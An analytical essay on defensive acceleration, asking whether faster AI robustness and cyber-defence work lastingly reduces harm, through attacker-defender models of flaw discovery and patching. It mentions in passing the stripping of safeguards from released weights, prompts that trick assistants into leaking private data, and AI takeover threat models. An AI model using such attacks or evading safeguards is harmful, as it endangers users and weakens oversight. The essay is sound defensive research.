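# Can speeding up defensive and robustness work change the course of AI's harms?

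## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

Defensive acceleration is a strategy for limiting harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want protections against attacks and failures to arrive sooner, so that attackers and faults in AI systems do less damage before those protections are in place. The work includes training AI models that are hard to trick, repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and filtering the air in buildings. People disagree about whether this work changes how the harm unfolds over the years or only postpones some of it.

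Suppose a records program used in thousands of hospitals contains an unnoticed flaw that a new AI model can find. For six months, only the model's developer and a few partners can use the model. After that, criminals have an equally capable one. If the program's vendor is a partner, it might find the flaw in month one, release a fix in month two and see most hospitals install it by month four, before criminals can exploit the flaw. If the vendor is not a partner, it learns of the flaw from break-ins in month seven and releases a fix in month eight, and most hospitals have it by month ten. The exposed period, during which an attack is feasible and the matching defence is not yet in place, then lasts four months. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend aiming for the first outcome, in which the most advanced AI systems find and fix flaws faster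 than widely available systems can exploit them.

### Robust models and resilient societies

An AI model's robustness is how well it keeps behaving as intended under unusual conditions or deliberate attack. A robust model refuses to help a criminal search the hospital program for flaws even when the criminal disguises the request, and a robust diagnostic tool does not misread a blurred scan. A society's resilience is its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whether or not the AI models themselves are safe. A hospital that can restore its records from an offline copy makes society more resilient.

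Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" slightly more narrowly, to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They sort responses by where each one interrupts the path from a harmful use of AI to the final damage. For example, to counter criminals who use AI to write convincing phishing emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to get (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), or plant misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

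They argue for working on society as well as on models because safeguards inside a model restrict only the people who use it with the safeguards on. Some developers release models without any. Small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Weights also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta offered them to researchers. And the number of developers grows as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

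Resilience without robustness would leave a gap too. A hospital that lets an AI system decide which patients to see first can come to harm even without an attacker.

### Three meanings of a changed trajectory

A trajectory here is the path of harm over time, and people who hope to change it may want quite different results. The most modest is less harm for a while. For example, the break-ins of months seven to ten do not happen, but from month eleven onwards harm is about the same as it would have been without the faster defensive work.

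Permanently lowering harm takes more than one early fix. The vendor might run the AI model on every new release before shipping it, or rewrite the program so that this type of flaw cannot occur. Either change would mean fewer break-ins in every later year than there would otherwise have been.

The most ambitious result is a different end state for the world, for instance because an irreversible catastrophe never took place. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg explains why timing could matter this much even if humanity eventually invents every important technology, since the order of invention is still open. If vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, he argues, they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. Inventing them later could not bring back the people who had died. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that some kinds of damage from AI may likewise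 become permanent if a harmful process runs unchecked even briefly.

So a head start of a few months could produce any of the three results. It depends on what those months would have held.

### The six premises

For earlier defence to make a lasting difference, six things have to be true.

1. Exposure: harm depends on how far, and for how long, attacks or failures outrun defences. If thieves can copy every record in the first week, cutting the exposed period from four months to one achieves little.
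2. Tractability: extra effort brings working defences forward. Money, staff or early access to a model must actually move the fix from month eight to month two.
3. Response: attackers' adaptation does not cancel the gain. Criminals who can no longer use the flaw may try the hospital's billing software, or telephone an employee and ask for a password.
4. Reach: people install the defences where the harm would fall. A fix that large hospitals apply within days does nothing for a clinic with no technical staff.
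5. Persistence: the gain would not soon have come anyway, or it averts harm that nobody can undo.
6. Net effect: side effects do not outweigh the benefit. A tool that finds flaws for the vendor may find them for a thief.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. Without exposure, tractability or reach, there is little gain, and a strong enough response from attackers cancels any gain. If only persistence fails, the work still reduces harm for a while, which may be well worth the effort. If net effect fails, the work has done harm overall. All six premises are matters of degree, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another. For example, software companies can write a fix quickly and still wait years for some customers to install it.

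Past projects give some reason to think that technologies can be deliberately sped up. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though he thinks them poor guides because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. His more ordinary example is solar power, where governments and companies kept investing while it was uncompetitive, and the price of a module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. He expects extra effort to work best on technologies that are simple or little studied, or that improve on something already in use.

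Persistence is harder to establish, because it requires judging what would have happened without the extra effort. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that markets supply safety well when customers bear a danger immediately and visibly. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when a danger is delayed, hard to measure, or falls on third parties. Extra defensive work should therefore add most where the people at risk are not the ones buying the product. The hospital program is one such case, since the hospital buys it and the patients lose their privacy.

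### From Bostrom to d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, which Nielsen quotes at length. Bostrom thought that someone would always break a ban on a commercially attractive technology, and that with some technologies, such as destructive machines that copy themselves, a single violation could end humanity. But he thought people had some power over how fast technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Nielsen considers him too dismissive of bans, which can be worth having even if they sometimes fail, just as a house lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

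Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea for research funders and regulators, who would adjust the relative timing of technologies to reduce a specific risk. The paper names three kinds of technology to bring forward, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in his own chapter. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks do on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying its source, and he includes seat belts and airbags among them. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels. The abstract of the paper's earlier working-paper version (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

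Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularised the idea as "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) he objects to plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and opaque power, and he looks for defences that people can use without depending on such a group. His list covers resilient physical infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true. He also argues that protection takes deliberate effort, and says the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to act.

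In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin responded to the criticism he had found most compelling. It holds that if AI matches humans in three years and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, follows three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences unless somebody also slows the dangerous work. Buterin, the best-known advocate of acceleration, largely accepted this. He now favours legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proves too weak, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps that allow more time to build the defences, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The six premises therefore cover only part of what he now supports when AI is advancing fast, because they concern acceleration alone.

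Bernardi and colleagues take as given which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread, and ask how society can reduce the harm they cause, much as climate adaptation takes some warming as given. But they also want developers to release their strongest systems in stages, which lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is foreseen or shown at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

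### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

All these proposals assume that people can recognise a protective technology in advance. Nielsen doubts that they can do so reliably. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks purely defensive, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended reaching superintelligence early, partly to protect against nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call superintelligence protective. He has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Funders increasingly use the category to decide what to support, so if they misclassify a technology, they could create the dangers they want to reduce.

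Buterin argued in 2023 that "ambiguity at the edges" does not invalidate a principle, any more than hard cases invalidate the idea of freedom. This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because missile shields and superintelligence are not edge cases.

Sandberg has a better answer. He thinks people can often judge a technology when the risk follows from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for them to watch its effects. Encryption that quantum computers cannot break is a clear case, because people can see the threat coming and the remedy acts on it directly. Sandberg admits that foresight can also fail badly. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandbrink and colleagues make the judgement easier by tying it to a specific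 risk. It is far easier to decide whether a repair to the hospital program lowers the risk from one flaw than whether a whole technology is good for the world. Nielsen himself grants that the answer is often reasonably clear for current technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials.

This reply works for narrow defences with direct effects. It works less well for an AI model that finds software flaws, because the model is useful to whoever runs it, and Sandberg expects his approach to be less successful with general-purpose technologies. It also doesn't settle the case of the missile shield, where the risk is specific but the difficulty is how the other side reacts. That is a question about response and net effect, and it is one reason to doubt that there is a single balance between offence and defence.

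### Which harms defences can reach

In fraud, computer intrusion and engineered disease, the attacker has to get past a barrier that defenders can strengthen, such as a bank's payment checks, a login or a population's immunity. In a 2025 essay, Buterin applies the same reasoning even to an AI takeover, with computer security against hacking, biological defence against a "super-plague" and better tools for judging information against mass persuasion. Harm from unreliable AI systems can also be reduced, because engineers can make the systems fail less often and users can have a person check important decisions.

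Job loss is different because it can happen without an attack or a malfunction. For example, a firm might replace its translators with a translation model that works exactly as intended. Bernardi and colleagues count compensation for lost wages as a form of adaptation, and they warn that a major disruption of the labour market could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. But these problems call for tax and welfare policy, and more robust models and faster software fixes would do little to address them.

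Defensive and robustness work may limit concentrated power in some cases and strengthen it in others. Buterin's 2023 essay describes how AI could let a handful of people control an entire country, because surveillance would no longer depend on the limited attention of human officials, and how such a regime might last forever. His later essay argues that defence helps indirectly. Where attack is easy, someone can take power by posing as everyone's protector and never give it up, and good defences weaken that claim. They help much less against a government or company that already controls the strongest AI systems. Robustness may even help it, since a dictator's opponents could not trick a robust model into working against him.

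## Mathematical models of how attackers respond to better defence

The response premise, that attackers' adaptation does not cancel the gain from earlier defence, is hard to test directly because nobody can rerun a year of cybercrime with the defences delivered later. Researchers have instead built simplified mathematical models of the contest between attackers and defenders. The models' results differ, mostly because of a few assumptions that researchers could check.

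### When both sides search harder

Suppose a program contains ten unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides search harder. In their model, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

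A × (N − D) / N

Here A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's effort and N is the number of flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and (N − D)/N is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Suppose there are 10 flaws. If both sides put in an effort of 2, the attacker expects to find 1.6 usable flaws. If a new AI tool doubles both efforts to 4, the number rises to 2.4. Another doubling, to 8, lowers it to 1.6, and at 10 the defender has found every flaw.

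When both sides put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can still use most of what it finds. When both put in a lot of effort, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". It also appears in their model of a ground invasion, where a small army leaves gaps in its defensive line but a large one doesn't.

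The number of usable flaws rises at first only because the attacker's effort is growing too. If the attacker's total stays at 5 flaws, each extra flaw the defender finds removes half a usable flaw on average, whether it is the defender's first or ninth. So there is no reason in this model to hold back defensive effort. But who else gets the tool matters, because releasing a flaw-finding AI tool to everyone at once can make software less safe for a while, even if defenders use it as much as attackers do.

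That period ends only if defenders can find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that finding a flaw is enough to close it, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They doubt that defenders could ever reach full coverage in missile defence, for instance. For software, they think the long run would clearly favour defence if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* similarly forecasts that AI should eventually favour defenders by allowing a much denser search, after a bumpy 2026 and 2027 in which fixes roll out slowly. Before AI, the search was limited by skilled labour, so both sides sampled only a few of the existing flaws.

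### Whether the flaws run out

That forecast depends on the supply of flaws being limited in practice. Lohn and Jackson (2022) had doubts about this in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They model the number of flaws found in week t as C × t^(−α), where C is the number found in the first week and α measures how quickly discoveries decline. They estimate that a fuzzer, a simple program that feeds random variations of an input to software until something breaks, finds about 85 flaws in its first week. Its α is between 2 and 4, so after a few months it finds almost nothing. People who hunt flaws for rewards from companies start at about 6 a week, but their α is only 0.4, so by this formula they still find more than one a week after a year.

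Lohn and Jackson then imagine two AI systems. The first is ten times faster than human hunters but no more inventive. The second starts at the human rate but is more inventive, with a tenth of the human α, so it would still be finding about five flaws a week in week 52. A vendor that wants to clean up a program before release should prefer the first. The second would keep finding flaws for years, which defenders could fix and attackers could use, and Lohn and Jackson warn that developing such systems could be counterproductive. They concede that no real program has infinitely many flaws, but they saw no sign in 2022 that human hunters were running out of flaws to find.

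*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick an assistant into leaking private data. Defenders are certain to close every attack eventually if the set of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some minimum chance of finding each open one, repairs work, and later updates don't undo the repairs. If the set keeps growing, for instance because assistants accept ever longer conversations, defenders still close each particular attack eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

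The number of attacks that each repair closes also makes a large difference. In one of their examples, every round of testing hits one attack at random. If there are 100 attacks and each needs a separate repair, their formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to close them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten, and one repair closes a whole family, the average is about 29. Work such as rewriting the hospital program so that a whole type of flaw cannot occur may therefore do more to exhaust the supply of attacks than a faster search for individual flaws.

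### Finding flaws faster or fixing them faster

After a vendor fixes a software flaw, the flaw is still dangerous on every computer whose owner has not installed the fix. Lohn and Jackson combine data on how long vendors take to write fixes, how long users take to install them, and how long attackers take to write code that exploits a flaw. For a flaw that became public before a fix existed, the share of computers that attackers can break into through it peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

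Most of that delay comes from installation, so the curve would hardly change even if vendors wrote every fix instantly. According to the one-page summary of CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, installing fixes five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%. But if AI wrote both exploits and fixes instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than if it wrote neither. Equal help for both sides would therefore favour attackers, because they can use an exploit at once, while defenders still have to get the fix installed. Instant exploits were hypothetical in 2022, but they are much less so after a 2026 campaign in which hundreds of AI agents achieved their first real break-in in under four hours.

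*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), which reports that campaign, reaches a starker version of the same conclusion. In its main model, attackers gather around an open flaw and each one attracts others. The average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if this crowd's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the rate at which they work through the queue of fixes.

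In the paper's numerical example, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at 0.25 and clear fixes at 0.20. The average flaw leads to 34 break-ins before defenders close it. If AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, defenders clear fixes at 1.20 but find flaws at only 0.50, while the crowd grows at 0.55. The average number of break-ins per flaw becomes infinite, because a few flaws that go unnoticed for a very long time attract enormous crowds.

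With these numbers, the average would have stayed finite if the defenders' capabilities had been multiplied by slightly more than 2.2 instead of 2. Near such a threshold, a modest further improvement could matter a great deal, provided it speeds up whichever step is slower. But the threshold depends on letting the number of attackers grow without limit. Cosandal and colleagues also try a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and the average then stays finite.

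### Attackers who decide how hard to try

In the models of Lohn and Jackson and of Cosandal and colleagues, attackers never react to the defender. Majumdar and Chavan's model lets the attacker react. The defender first chooses how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing systems after a break-in. The attacker sees these investments and then decides how hard to search for flaws.

In an illustrative example, the defender raises its rate of finding flaws from 1 to 4, and the attacker responds by raising its own rate from 4 to 6. The chance of a break-in still falls from 80% to 60%. When the defender's rate reaches 16, the attacker's falls back to 4 and the chance of a break-in is 20%. At 25, the attacker stops searching. In this model, attackers may work harder against a better defence, but their extra effort never makes a break-in more likely than it was before the improvement.

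All this attacker can do, though, is search faster. Real attackers can also make the defences themselves work less well, for instance by learning what a hospital's detection software looks for and avoiding it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this possibility. The chance that an attack succeeds is

q = q₀·h / (q₀·h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ·d·s))

The symbols mean the following:

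- q₀ is the chance of success before either side invests in AI.
- h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. It is 1 when attackers use no AI.
- d is the amount of AI-based defence.
- δ is how much each unit of that defence achieves. It falls as attackers invest in AI.
- s is how much useful information about attacks the defence has to work with.

Attackers gain from either a higher h or a lower δ. A higher h helps them against every target, as when AI writes more convincing phishing emails. A lower δ makes defences less effective, so it helps attackers only against targets that have defences. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

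Suppose a hospital faces a 20% chance of a break-in and s is 1. The hospital then invests in defence, and the attackers respond.

| Situation | h | δ | d | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| The hospital invests | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.8% |
| The attackers respond | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 20% |
| Same attackers, no defence | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 33% |

The attackers had to both double their strength and weaken the defence to undo the hospital's gain. Doubling their strength alone would have raised the chance to about 9%, and weakening the defence alone would have raised it to about 11%.

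With no defence, the same attackers would have had a 33% chance of success instead of 20%, so the defence stops about 13 attacks in every 100. Anyone who only compares the hospital before and after will miss this, because the chance is 20% both times, and may conclude that the money was wasted.

That comparison assumes that the attackers would have improved anyway. Suppose instead that they choose either to improve fully or not at all. Improving raises their chance of success against a defended hospital by 15 percentage points, from 4.8% to 20%, but against an undefended one by only 13 points, from 20% to 33%. If improving costs them as much as a 14-point gain is worth, they will do it only when the hospital is defended. If the hospital invests in defence, both sides therefore spend money and the chance of a break-in stays at 20%.

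Bono thinks this kind of provocation may explain why attackers first adopted AI, when it was expensive. Now that the tools cost almost nothing to adopt, he argues, attackers use them whatever the defender does. If he is right, 33% is the fair comparison, and the attackers' response reduces the gain from defence without cancelling it. The returns still diminish, because the more defence a hospital has, the more attackers gain by making it less effective.

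### Early and late starts can end in the same place

In Bono's model, both sides keep adjusting their investment towards the best response to the other's current level. Under the model's assumptions, the levels they eventually settle at don't depend on where they start. Investing earlier therefore reduces harm only until they settle. A hospital that invests late suffers more break-ins along the way, but ends up with the same chance of a break-in as one that invested early.

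The result depends on the contest having a single equilibrium, a pair of investment levels that neither side wants to change. Bono shows that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest if each extra unit of attackers' AI adds less strength than the one before and attackers' AI doesn't wear down defences too quickly. Roughly, δ may fall no faster than 1/(1 + βa), where a is the attackers' investment and β is a constant. If δ falls exponentially, there may be several equilibria. Where the contest ends could then depend on where it began, and an early start might have a permanent effect. The proof also doesn't rule out further equilibria in which one side invests nothing.

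Convergence also requires gradual adjustment, because large jumps can overshoot. The result further assumes that costs don't change, that AI improves only through the two sides' own investment, and that no break-in does permanent damage. The possibility of permanent damage is one of the main reasons to think timing matters, so a result that leaves it out isn't evidence that timing doesn't matter.

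At an equilibrium where both sides invest, the chance of a break-in for a given level of attackers' effort is proportional to the square root of the cost of defence, so cutting that cost to a quarter would halve the chance. Buying existing defences a year sooner does not change the equilibrium, but research that makes defence permanently cheaper can change it, unless the same research would soon have happened anyway.

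Attackers and defenders also probably won't have time to reach a stable balance. If new AI models keep changing what attackers can do, both sides may spend most of their time adjusting, and a defender that adapts quickly would suffer less harm each year. Consistently acting early would then have a lasting benefit, even though the benefit of any single early investment fades.

### Shared warnings and private spending

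A hospital has many ways in, including its email, its billing software and its scanners. Bono's main result concerns what happens as their number, N, grows. He defines a ratio that compares how much one more unit of attack raises the chance of a break-in with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. Above 1, the attacker gets more from the next unit. If the hospital's security staff have a fixed amount of attention to divide among all the ways in, the ratio before either side has invested is

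r × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where r is the ratio for a single way in. The symbol γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning at one point helps detection at the others.

Suppose r is 0.5, so that defence has the advantage at any single entry point. With ten entry points and no sharing of warnings, the ratio is 5, which strongly favours the attacker. Doubling the effectiveness of the hospital's defensive AI only lowers it to 2.5. Raising γ to 0.5 instead lowers it to about 0.9, and full sharing returns it to 0.5 regardless of the number of entry points. This is why Bono considers shared information more important than private capability. The effect is weaker if monitoring is automated and costs little to extend, because adding entry points then weakens the defence at each one less. Bono also treats γ as given, so the model leaves out the cost of connecting the warnings.

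Bono proves this only for a single organisation that connects its own warnings. He also makes the broader claim that organisations together spend too much on private defence and too little on warning each other. He argues for this from standard economics and acknowledges that he has not derived it from a model with many defenders.

Two hospitals illustrate the argument about private spending. A successful break-in at the first would earn criminals $100,000, and 10% of attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth $10,000 on average. A successful break-in at the second would earn $60,000, and 15% of attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth $9,000. The criminals therefore attack the first. If the first hospital cuts the success rate to 8%, an attempt there is worth only $8,000, and the criminals move to the second. The first hospital has escaped the attack, but the criminals' expected takings have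 fallen by only $1,000, from $10,000 to $9,000.

A shared warning protects both hospitals, so each has an incentive to let the other do the work of producing it. The essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) similarly argues that when defensive AI systems exchange their findings, a flaw that one of them discovers can quickly be fixed for everyone who uses the software. Bono notes, however, that if attackers corrupt an update from a trusted supplier, shared warnings can reveal what the intruders do next but cannot stop the update from spreading.

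This is a plausible argument that funders who want to speed up defence should support shared systems before helping individual firms outspend each other, though the part about many organisations still needs a proper model or data.

### Is there one balance to shift?

People often describe the aim of this work as shifting "the offence-defence balance". *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) def
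ined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said the concept had no agreed definition and nobody could measure it.

An essay from The Course Correct makes the more basic objection that there is no single balance between attack and defence. In its example, Countryland is flat and exposed, while its rival Nationplace is mountainous and has built its army for attack. If Countryland attacks, it must spend 3 for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defence, so the ratio is 3:1 and favours the defender. If Nationplace attacks, the ratio is 1:6, which strongly favours the attacker. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, and a product below one means that the conflict as a whole favours attack. Countryland must spend 6 to offset each unit Nationplace spends on attack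 but only 3 to overcome each unit it spends on defence, so Countryland may be tempted to strike first.

A modest improvement in defence might not remove that temptation. If Countryland's new fortifications changed the 1:6 ratio to 1:4, the product would be 3:4, still below one. In the essay, Countryland builds walls that bring the ratio to 1:1. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons and has not used them for fear that the disease would spread to its own people. The walls now protect Stateground from that spread, which makes attacking Countryland more attractive. The example is contrived, but it shows that a purely defensive measure can make one conflict safer and another more dangerous.

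*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong advantage for defence is best for them. A moderate advantage for offence is worst, because the states need large armies to deter each other and any wars that break out are big. Under a strong advantage for offence, wars are more likely but shorter and less costly. Moving from there only part of the way towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off, which is another reason for caution about rival states.

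*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither possible nor desirable, partly because people use the term for money spent, damage done, the power to coerce and several other things. He thinks it is more useful to ask how AI will change the situation, and he still wants technology and policy to help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe had already suggested speaking of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

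The objection is weaker when the roles of attacker and defender are fixed. A hospital will not attack the criminals who threaten it, so there is no second ratio to multiply by. The essay's author accepts that the defenders are easy to identify in cases such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen, and still regards careful defensive work as an important part of protection against catastrophe, alongside diplomacy and better political institutions. A defensive strategy can still rest on narrow claims, each about one kind of attack, one set of attackers and one group of people to protect. None of these models implies that better defensive technology will by itself make rival powers peaceful.

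### What would show which model fits

Researchers could measure how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, and they show that more overlap would favour defence. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 real flaws that AI systems had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, while one attempt by each of the four leading models found a combined 68 on average. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, four independent searches of that strength would have found about 80, so the models tend to find the same flaws, though the overlap is far from complete. A single attempt found only about two-thirds of what the same model found in four, so a vendor that checks its program once may miss flaws that an attacker using the same model will find.

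*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) found much less overlap, using six flaws linked to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Six flaws are too few to show whether this pattern is general. If it is, fixing flaws that only the strongest model can find would prevent few break-ins at first, and most of the benefit would come once attackers had models of similar strength.

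Researchers could also search the same programs repeatedly and record whether serious flaws become rarer, and whether they disappear faster than new code adds them. A steady decline would support the hopeful half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, while a constant stream of flaws would support Lohn and Jackson's worry. For the model of Cosandal and colleagues, researchers would need to measure separately how fast attackers gather around a new flaw, how long defenders take to find it, and how long they take to fix it.

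Bono's two channels are harder to tell apart, because both lead to more break-ins. Tracking similar organisations with and without a given defence as attackers improve would help. If break-ins rise in both groups but the defended group keeps its advantage, attackers are mainly getting stronger. If the advantage shrinks, they are learning to get around the defence, and how fast it shrinks is evidence about whether the contest has one equilibrium or several. Tracking attacks on the neighbours of newly protected organisations would show how much of the private benefit comes only from diverting attacks to others.

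Testing the convergence result would require the longest study. It would have to compare organisations that adopted a defence early with similar ones that adopted it late, several years after both had reached the same level of protection. If the early adopters still suffered fewer break-ins, something in the real contest between attackers and defenders would be preserving a head start that fades in Bono's model.

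## When earlier work changes the outcome and when it only changes the date

In Bono's model, the effect of an early start fades because attackers and defenders settle at the same levels whenever they begin. Often an early start has no lasting effect simply because somebody would have built the defence a little later anyway. Suppose criminals become able to break into hospitals' records in month 12, and a defence that stops them would arrive in month 30. If extra effort brings the defence forward to month 24, the exposed period shrinks from 18 months to 12.

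If the criminals break into the same number of hospitals every month, the extra effort prevents six months of break-ins out of 18, or 33%. If the monthly number starts at a and changes by a fraction g each month, n months of exposure lead to this many break-ins:

a × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

The table assumes 100 break-ins in the first month.

| Monthly attacks | Break-ins in 18 months | Break-ins in 12 months | Prevented |
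|---|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 (33%) |
| Grow 10% a month | 4,560 | 2,140 | 2,420 (53%) |
| Shrink 10% a month | 850 | 720 | 130 (16%) |

Bringing the defence forward by six months always removes the last six months of exposure. Those are the worst months if attacks are growing, which might happen as criminals copy each other and their tools get cheaper. Attacks might instead shrink over time, because criminals rob the easiest targets first or hospitals take precautions of their own, and then criminals will have done most of the damage before those last six months. So a funder who knows only that a project will save six months knows little about how much harm it will prevent.

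None of these patterns changes the end state. From month 30 onwards, the hospitals have the same defence and suffer the same number of break-ins whether or not anybody made the extra effort. Preventing 2,420 break-ins before then may well justify the effort.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

The result is different if some of the harm is irreversible. Suppose each month of exposure also carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe from which society cannot recover. The cumulative chance is about 17% over 18 months and about 11% over 12 months. After month 30 the monthly risk is the same either way, but the difference of about five percentage points is permanent, because later defences cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

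Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor private copies. If researchers invented a safeguard that users couldn't remove, it would protect only models released afterwards. Inventing it six months earlier could therefore prevent a particular dangerous model from circulating permanently without it.

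With lock-in, people could in principle reverse the harm, but arrangements made during the exposed period stop them. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract for an insecure records system gains little from a safer one that comes on the market a year later. Buterin fears a permanent surveillance state, which would be lock-in on a far larger scale.

### Damage that weakens later defence

Early damage can also leave people less able to defend themselves later. Suppose break-ins cause a hospital 12 units of damage a month and its staff can repair 10, so unrepaired damage grows by 2 units a month until a new defence stops the break-ins. If unrepaired damage reaches 30 units, so many experienced staff will have left that the hospital cannot recover, even with the defence. If the defence arrives after 18 months, the damage will have passed that point. If it arrives after 12 months, the damage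 will be only 24 units, and the staff can clear it. Getting the defence six months earlier therefore saves the hospital. It would not affect the hospital's survival if the breaking point were 20 units, since the hospital would close either way, or 40, since it would survive either way.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence pursuing a harmful goal, causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it might otherwise have survived causes a permanent collapse.

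Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

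One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in each sector watch for warning signs and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But the paper doesn't estimate where the breaking points are, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether an earlier defence would prevent a collapse or only postpone it.

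The distinction still affects which work is worth speeding up. If accumulative risk is real, ordinary defences against fraud, break-ins and fake videos help society withstand later shocks, so a temporary reduction in harm can have a permanent effect. They do much less against decisive risk, where the main concern is whether protections that work against a superintelligence exist before somebody builds one.

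### Lasting dangers and single transitions

Some dangers last as long as a particular condition does. While anyone can order dangerous DNA without a check, every month brings some risk, so ending that condition sooner always helps. Other dangers arise at a single transition, such as the first time a company lets an AI system run its research unsupervised. Earlier work reduces these dangers only if the defence would otherwise not be ready in time.

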